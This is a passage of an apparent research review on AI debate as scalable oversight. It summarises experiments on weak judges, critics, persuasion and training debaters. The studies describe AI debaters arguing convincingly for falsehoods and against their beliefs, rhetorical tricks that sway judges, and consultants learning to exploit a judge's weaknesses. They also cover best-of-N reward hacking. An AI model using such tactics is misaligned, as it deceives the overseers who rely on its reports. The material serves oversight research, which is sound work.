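Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended these tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judges were weaker models than the debaters but had the same information on most tasks. When the researchers assigned sides at random, debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

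Part of the reason is that the judge has less to gain. A judge that can't see the story can do little better than guess, while one that sees the mathematics problem can try to solve it. The debaters' evidence is also harder to use. A judge can accept a verified quotation at once, but it has to check a step in a calculation, and if it is too weak to solve the problem, it may be too weak to check the step. The opponent's objection then adds another claim that the judge can't assess. In later experiments on code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

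Kenton, Siegel and colleagues first made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, so they also ran a version in which the model chose its answer. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, but these results also depend on how often the model can answer correctly on its own.

Stronger debaters modestly improved the judges' accuracy in these experiments. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The debaters' success stayed about the same as their general ability increased, while the judge did better as its own ability increased. The debaters' flat results are unsurprising, since any gain for one debater is a loss for its opponent. The judge's gains suggest that improving the judge may help more than improving both debaters.

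### Arguing for and against one's own belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied truthfulness in a different sense, by varying whether a debater believed what it argued. They used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, which had no correct answer to assign. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. Another was whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they do not have.

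Carro and colleagues kept the 145 questions on which each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) held a stable position even after rewording. When asked each question six times, the models hardly varied their answers. They averaged between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 for complete consistency to about 1.1 for answers spread evenly over three categories. The researchers still call their method of measuring belief relatively weak, because a model might repeat a position without holding it in any deeper sense.

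Before some debates and consultancies, a model chose which side to defend. Its instructions described a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own belief. In one example, the model thought duty should come before retribution, and the instructions described the judge as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, even though no debate training had rewarded them for arguing against their beliefs. They rarely switched when the instructions did not describe the judge.

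The debates took two forms, each with three turns per debater and about 200 words per turn. In simultaneous debates, each debater wrote without seeing the other's argument for that round. In sequential debates, the second debater could read and answer the first debater's latest argument, and had the last word. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged both kinds.

In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won far more of the sequential debates than chance would explain. If a trainer used these verdicts as rewards, part of the reward would depend on speaking order. Simultaneous debates avoid this problem, and the researchers could also show them to the judge in both orders.

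Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%. In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 111, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13, GPT-4o scored −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88. The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its belief and those in which it argued against it. All four models had higher debate ratings, and more success in consultancies, when they agreed with the side they were defending.

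Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But another explanation fits the results equally well. The four models often shared moral priorities. For instance, they favoured the law on every question that set obeying the law against keeping a promise. If all four models believe one side, a debater arguing for its belief always argues for that side. That side may win because it is easier to defend or because the judge already agrees with it, whatever the debater believes.

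The judge's behaviour makes this a serious possibility. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal. They had each model argue both sides, which makes comparisons between models fair but does not separate the effect of a debater's belief from the merits of the side. A cleaner test would use questions on which the debaters disagree with each other, or on which they all disagree with the judge.

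They also compared individual arguments outside the debates. Another model, GPT-5-chat, read pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat was not told which side the writing model believed. It usually rated the argument against that model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It rated the argument for the belief as the less aggressive one slightly more often.

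Models won more debates when they argued for their beliefs, but GPT-5-chat rated their arguments higher when they argued against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and often leads them to give longer, more elaborate accounts, which may seem better, but they doubt that this explanation applies to AI. The two results could also differ because one model gave the verdicts and another rated the arguments. Either way, rewarding the apparent quality of each argument instead of the verdict on the debate might encourage models to argue for things they do not believe.

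### Judges who begin with the wrong answer

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had no strong opinions before the debates. Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 study so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. This let them count both the judges debate corrected and those it misled.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had a general belief that made one of the statements more plausible. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft is likely to reject the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

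Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were humans who were not experts. They chose a statement and gave their confidence, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered again. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
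| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

Debate corrected 35% of the judges who began with the wrong answer, slightly less than the 41% consultancy corrected. Its advantage came from misleading fewer of the judges who began with the right answer, 11% compared with 44% in consultancy. This makes sense if judges tend to follow a lone consultant, who argued for the false statement half the time.

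The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was still only 57.6%, which gives a reward gap of 0.15. A sample of 92 judges is too small to establish that the true gap is above zero. The 8.9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy is also inconclusive, since its standard error is about 7.6 points. The clearest evidence for debate is that 19 judges changed to the right answer and only four to the wrong one.

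Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. This result is compatible with people having learned something general from the debate, but also with guessing.

Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled judges from several debate conditions and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and kept 27.6% of the judgments. After consultancy, average confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. Weighting verdicts by confidence might therefore improve the reward in debate but make it worse in consultancy.

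Combining judges also helped. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.31. But each reward then requires three judges. Letting judges discuss the debate together made them more confident but not more accurate.

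### Weaker AI models as judges

The same debates helped AI judges less consistently. The models could already get most of the facts right, so Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which the instructions gave the judge a general belief, true in half the cases and false in the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before | After | Assigned belief: before | After |
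|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 with no assigned belief, and of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with an assigned belief. The other changes, including all those for the three small open models, were not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy with no assigned belief fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

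The averages combine changes in opposite directions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when its assigned belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, so debate seemed to strengthen whatever belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when its assigned belief was false. These results may partly reflect how each model follows instructions. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, and those instructions could be read as contradictory.

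People improved more than the AI judges because they had more to learn, but the AI judges were still more accurate after debate. With no assigned belief, all five models in the table were right at least 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people. Final accuracy matters more to a trainer than improvement, and the AI judges would have provided a much larger reward gap on these questions, mostly because they already knew the answers. Debate training is meant for questions whose answers the judge does not know, and the results with assigned false beliefs give reason for caution about such questions.

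Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to join the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven judges that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

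The design may have made the false side easier to refute than it would be in training. The debaters had to keep their arguments consistent with the general belief behind their statement. So in the debate about flight bans, one debater had to argue as though no working supersonic airliner existed, and its opponent could mention Concorde. A model free to choose its own lie would probably avoid one so easy to expose.

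The questions were also structurally simple. Carro and colleagues explain that they were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, not because they required long reasoning. The study therefore provides good evidence about judges' prior beliefs but almost none about argument length.

### Persuasive style and longer speeches

A debater can also gain an advantage through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated style from truth in debates about short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts in the story. The judges had not read the story and relied on what the debaters told them.

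In each altered debate, the researchers rewrote only one side's arguments. They used four techniques: emphasising information the judge had learned early on, committing logical fallacies, adding jargon and making the argument longer. Each technique sometimes helped the true accusation and sometimes the false one. There were four ordinary debates and 64 altered ones, and 369 people each judged one debate.

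On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. Too few people saw each technique for any single estimate to be significant, so the experiment does not show which technique works best.

A shift of that size matters when the true side has only a small advantage. In Carro and colleagues' debates with human judges, the true side won 57.6% of the time. It would have won 49% if only the false side had gained 8.6 points from its style. The techniques might cancel out if both sides used them, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Even then, debaters would have a reason to learn them, because a debater that argued plainly would be at a disadvantage against one that used them.

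Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore describe techniques that had already been selected for effectiveness, so they are a poor estimate of how much ordinary rhetoric matters. They are more relevant to training, because training also keeps whatever persuades the judge.

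The result for longer speeches provides little evidence about argument length as the theorems use the term. It is also unclear whether judges responded to the word count or to the extra supporting reason that the longer versions included.

The debates in these AI experiments were mostly free-form. Debaters could make any points they liked within a word limit, without the concessions and cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues introduced after their own free-form debates failed. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

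### Why training could change the results

Existing models may be poor advocates for falsehood because their developers trained them to be honest and helpful. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which non-programmers judged debates about what code would output. The researchers abandoned it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. If the false side loses because its advocate is unwilling or unpractised, the result is weak evidence of how a debater that has learned to win would perform.

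Training could reverse the result of an experiment with fixed debaters. Suppose a debater defending false answers uses ten tactics equally often, and nine of them win 35% of debates while the tenth wins 65%. The false side wins 38% on average, so the truthful side would usually win without training. But training would make the successful tactic more common. If the debater eventually used only that tactic and its opponent did not improve, the false side would win 65% of debates. The reward gap would fall from 0.24 to −0.30 with the same questions and judge.

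With training, a truthful debater might also learn to expose the successful tactic, and the judge might learn to recognise it. An average over fixed debaters can't show which side would improve faster. It also can't show how a model rewarded for winning would choose its answers, because researchers chose the answers in most of these experiments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that they had no direct evidence about debate as a training method. They considered it sensible to study fixed models before putting effort into training. That seems reasonable, since a judge that cannot recognise the truth when models argue weakly for falsehoods is unlikely to reward truth reliably once the models argue better.

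A commenter on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposed a more demanding test of the consultant that chooses its own answer. Researchers would train it to be as convincing as possible and add a small reward for being wrong. If the consultant still came to prefer correct answers, the judge must be substantially easier to convince of them. If the small reward made it dishonest, its earlier honesty would have been a habit that depended little on the judge's verdicts.

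## When a critic improves a weaker judge's labels

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and most other tests of fixed models, researchers assigned at least some of the debaters' answers. In training, a model would choose its own answer, and the judge would have to label it correct or incorrect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic improves a weaker judge's labels in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They did not train any models, but treated the labels as the rewards a proposer would have received.

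### Tasks and models

The first experiments used two kinds of task whose answers a program can check. CodeContests+ is a set of competitive programming problems, and a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if every cell is right. In both tasks, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters have no hidden text to quote.

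In each pairing, the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge could:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% |

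The critic is a second copy of the debater. It reads the proposer's answer, works through the problem and decides whether it agrees. The two then exchange rebuttals, and the judge gives a verdict on the answer. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tested two shorter formats, one in which the judge sees only the answer and one in which it also sees the critic's first message.

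### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For correct answers, precision (P) is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for identifying wrong answers.

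They preferred macro-F1 to accuracy because it penalises a judge that always agrees with a lone consultant. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The table compares consultancy with debate. The acceptance rates and reward gaps are approximate, and follow from the published error rates.

| Debater / judge | Macro-F1: consultancy | Debate | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy | Debate | Reward gap: consultancy | Debate |
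|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 61% | 33% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.91 | 49% | 22% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 70% | 47% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 42% | 42% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 38% | 43% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. On those three, wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all answers, while wrongful rejections changed by less than three points. The reward gap grew by more than half on all three, which should speed up training if the debaters keep behaving the same way.

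The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Each puzzle pairing had only about 120 puzzles, and the confidence intervals are about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. On code, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, so it rejected many correct answers when it heard only from the proposer. This lowered the baseline and accounted for about half of the original gain.

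A commenter pointed out that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as reward gaps in reply, and the same three pairings improved significantly. The amount of text does not explain the gains either. Adding a second consultant, who proposed and defended a separate answer, made no detectable difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

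### A critic with better judgement

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

Whether a critic improves a judge's labels depends on whether it labels answers more accurately than the judge does when the judge sees the answer alone. Being better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough. Every debater model had that advantage, solving 60% to 74% of the problems alone but correctly labelling 76% to 91% of proposed answers. The critics' scores below are calculated from their published error rates. The last two columns show how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

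| Debater / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

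In the three pairings that improved, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge. In the other two, it was no better or slightly worse, so the judge had little to learn from it.

Another experiment supports this part of the condition more directly because it changed only the judge. The researchers kept the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the smaller judge with that same model. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 after debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could already find most of what the critic had been pointing out.

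### A judge that checks

One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but it should have rejected any below 2n − 1, the smallest possible total, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and accepted it. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing input of three nodes and a total of three, where the minimum is five. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the program on that input and rejected it. Elasky and colleagues note that the judge didn't have to become an expert programmer to do this.

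In another problem, a gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input as one the program got wrong, although it misreported what the program printed. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence that judges must check for themselves is weaker than these examples suggest. Claude Opus, a language model, decided which verdicts involved real checking, and nobody had yet compared its decisions with a person's. In their June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. On the three pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within about three points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic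 was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably err more on questions that are also hard for the judge, so deference doesn't explain the whole drop. But a judge that checked reliably should have corrected more of the critic's mistakes.

If the judge only repeats the critic's opinion, a trainer could leave out the judge and use the critic's label as the reward. The judge becomes essential when the critic has a reason to mislead it.

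### One critique was enough

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and the small differences in macro-F1 went in both directions. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a trainer who only needs a label could produce an answer, ask for one independent critique and show both to the judge. They leave open the possibility that rebuttals are useful in training, where debaters might learn to use them better. Kenton and colleagues' training experiments address this possibility.

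This result is about turns, and we can learn little from it about argument length. A single failing input refutes a program of any length. The critic may have to work hard to find that input, but the judge only has to trace the program on it. In many of the puzzles, the critic can likewise point to one cell or one worked example that contradicts the proposed rule. So the critic's first message can give the judge something small enough to check.

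A long proof or a research plan may offer no such shortcut. If the critic can only say that a large section is wrong, the judge needs further exchanges to narrow the dispute, as in the halving protocols. The rebuttals in this experiment weren't designed to do that. Both debaters wrote each round at the same time and kept defending their positions. The researchers also didn't examine whether longer questions or answers made the judge more likely to change its verdict.

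Even on these tasks, the critics agreed with between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers. In at least 85% of the missed cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's way of looking at the problem, such as its mistaken rule for a puzzle, and checked the answer against that. These misses look more like ordinary oversights than the result of obfuscated arguments, though no one tested whether the critics could have found the flaws with more effort.

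Mathematics raises a different difficulty. Elasky and colleagues first left it out because models often reached the right answer by nonsensical steps. A critic could then expose a real flaw in the reasoning although the answer was correct, and the judge had to label only the answer. When they added olympiad problems in June, debate significantly beat consultancy for two of three pairings, bringing the total to five of eight. The comparison with the judge that saw only the answer is less favourable:

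| Debater / judge, mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than when the judge saw only the answer. For gpt-oss, debate mostly avoided the harm from the consultant's speeches, which had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. A trainer choosing a method should therefore compare debate with showing the judge only the answer, as well as with consultancy.

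### A grading aid or an adversary?

A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate objected that the setup is "a scaffolded grader" because the critic is free to agree. The commenter thought the experiment shows that a second opinion helps, which is unsurprising, but doesn't show whether a judge can cope with a critic that is trying to win.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They let the critic choose its position because the consultant in their baseline also chose its answer, and they planned to train models on both cooperative and adversarial versions. Under their proposed cooperative rewards, the debaters gain or lose when they disagree. If they agree, both lose if the judge finds them wrong, and otherwise neither receives anything.

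The objection seems right about what the present results can show. The larger Qwen critic objected to about 73% of wrong answers and only 5% of correct ones, so its objecting was already strong evidence that an answer was wrong. These figures correspond to d and s in the toy model from the background section. If a reward of 1 − r pushed s towards 1, the judge would have to tell real flaws from invented ones, and its poor recall when the critic was wrong suggests it would find this difficult.

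The proposed rewards might reduce the problem. If the critic gains as much from a successful attack as it loses from a failed one, attacking a correct answer raises its expected reward only when the judge is more than 50% likely to believe the invented flaw. But a critic in training could learn which invented flaws the judge believes more than half the time.

### The condition or general ability?

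With only five pairings, we can't tell whether the proposed condition or general ability explains the improvement. The three pairings that improved included the most capable models, and in all three the critic had better judgement and the judge usually checked what the critic said. In the other two, neither part of the condition held. The critic and judge also always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots. Testing a capable judge that tends to repeat what it hears, or a weak judge trained to check, could help separate the two explanations.

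Earlier results with weaker models fit either explanation. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debate with GPT-5-mini debaters and a GPT-5-nano judge, and with Qwen3-8B debaters and a Qwen3-4B judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. On code, when two GPT-5-mini proposers were both wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after two consultancies. The judge seemed to act as if one of two confident debaters had to be right. Elasky and Nakasako later traced the many wrongful acceptances to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the code benchmark, so the weakness of the models may not be the main cause.

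*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* examines the ability gap across more models. Engels, Baek and colleagues rated 13 models as judges and debaters, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general Elo scores. They used the lines to estimate how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one, adding intermediate models as overseers where that helped. Estimated success generally fell as the Elo gap grew. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger model would be expected to win about 91% of direct comparisons, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other tests, which involved a social deduction game, hidden flaws in code and a simulated escape by an AI.

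Debate's apparent lead is misleading because a judge choosing a side at random would be right half the time. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the tested models' general scores spanned less than 300 points and each debate dataset supplied only 20 questions.

These estimates measure how often oversight succeeds, while Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic adds. A judge much weaker than the debaters has more to gain from a critic but may be less able to check the critic's claims. How well a judge solves the problems alone is a poor guide to how well it can check those claims. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the puzzles, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet after a debate Flash labelled 92% of the stronger model's answers correctly.

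## Selecting and fine-tuning debaters to win

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that were free to agree with the proposer, so it remained unclear how a judge copes with a critic that tries to win. Researchers can study this without full reinforcement learning by keeping only a debater's most persuasive outputs or by fine-tuning the debater on a modest number of judged debates.

### Best-of-N selection

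In best-of-N selection, a model produces N outputs, a judge scores them, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the method can make reward hacking worse if the scores are flawed.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that earns the judge's top score. A random answer is wrong in this way 5% of the time, but the top-scoring answer of ten is 40% of the time, and the top-scoring answer of twenty is 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring outputs more common, so selecting the top-scoring answer can preview what a judge would reward using little compute.

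Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. As outputs were optimized more strongly against a smaller model, their scores from the large model first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of a model's outputs haven't changed and grows as they move away from their original values. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

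Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than selection to produce the same effects. It also peaked higher when Gao and colleagues plotted the large model's score against the smaller model's, but the curves for the two methods otherwise looked similar. This similarity is the main reason to use selection as a stand-in for training.

An improvement at N = 10 might still disappear under stronger selection pressure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true quality may change as the pressure increases: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

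How much pressure helps also depends on how much data the judge was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied reward models trained on M comparisons between answers. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds log M, more pressure brings no further gain. Raising M from 100,000 to a million lifts that ceiling by only about 10%.

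### Training the debaters and the judge together

In a 2023 Anthropic update, Radhakrishnan applied both selection and reinforcement learning to debates about QuALITY stories. The judge read a question, two possible answers and one argument for each, but not the story. The debaters were copies of a model based on Anthropic's Claude 2. Neither saw the other's argument, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Software marked the genuine quotations, and the judge was instructed to trust only those.

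To select arguments, Radhakrishnan kept the one that made the judge most confident when the opponent's argument was a one-sentence placeholder. In reinforcement learning, the argument for the judge's chosen answer earned a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the other argument lost the same amount. Both methods made the debaters more persuasive, and their effects added up. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman put the improvement at 100 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 64% of debates against the original model.

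Judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the judge was also being trained on the correct answers, and both accuracy figures average over the same set of debaters, so the rise reflects the judge's training rather than the debaters'. With the judge held fixed, Anthropic found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, though a difference in skill between the two debaters did seriously affect accuracy.

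Bowman emphasised that the whole system became better at finding the truth even though the dishonest debater became more effective. That is encouraging, but training the judge required the correct answers. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on questions with known answers, then freezing it while the debaters learned a new task. This would be a better test because the judge would have to apply what it had learned to questions whose answers it had never seen.

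### Fine-tuning on pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to predict the verdicts and confidence of human judges, about 10% of whom were wrong. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters.

An earlier account of the project by the NYU Alignment Research Group shows why the judge needed this preparation. The researchers altered speeches for the wrong answer, either by restating the question with that answer at the beginning and end or by adding an ending that imitated the judge's verdict. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points before fine-tuning and had no effect afterward.

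The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned from transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4. Arnesen and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method takes two outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the other, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. They produced the pairs as follows:

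1. At each of its two turns, the debater writes two speeches for the same answer.
2. The debate continues separately from each speech.
3. Each speech receives the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer, taken over the debates that contain the speech.

Ordinary DPO uses only which of two speeches was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches scored 0.7 and 0.5, they trained the model to prefer the better one with a probability of about 80%. For scores of 0.52 and 0.50, the target probability was only about 53%.

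The trained debater won 67% of debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version before DPO. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, which adds 0.08 to the reward gap. Consultants also became more persuasive, and their acceptance rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debate, 75% after double consultancy, 72% after ensembled consultancy and 68% after ordinary consultancy. Most of debate's nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and at most two points could have come from the debaters' replies to each other.

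By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the trained judge was 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit the trained judge's particular weaknesses.

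Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters can't answer each other, as after two-turn debates, though a second turn might still help on questions that need longer arguments. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy, and only the debaters' training differs. Judge accuracy was equal for the two at the start of training, but it was higher for debate at every point measured in the second half, and significantly higher at all but the last. Training against an opponent therefore seems to improve what a model learns, even if the two never reply to each other.

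### Arguing for the false answer half the time

As Kenton and colleagues note, Radhakrishnan and, separately, Arnesen and colleagues assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time. This tests the judge rigorously, because a practised debater argues for the wrong answer in every debate. But debaters who are assigned their answers cannot learn from this training to choose the true one.

In Arnesen and colleagues' method, both speeches in a training pair defend the same answer, so the update never compares a true answer with a false one. The model learns to argue better for whichever answer it is assigned. In Radhakrishnan's version, arguments for correct answers receive higher rewards on average because the judge is usually right, but the prompt still determines which answer the model defends.

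The four-point rise in judge accuracy therefore means that practice helped the true side more than the false side, not that the debater became more truthful. Arnesen and colleagues did let the debater choose a side before DPO, and it chose correctly 66% of the time, but they used these choices only to sort the questions by difficulty.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In a 2026 study, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment let the proposer choose its own answer and measured the proposer's accuracy. Earlier best-of-N experiments, including those of Khan, Hughes and colleagues, measured the judge's accuracy.

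For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These form a tree, and each path through it is a short debate. The judge read the debate and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

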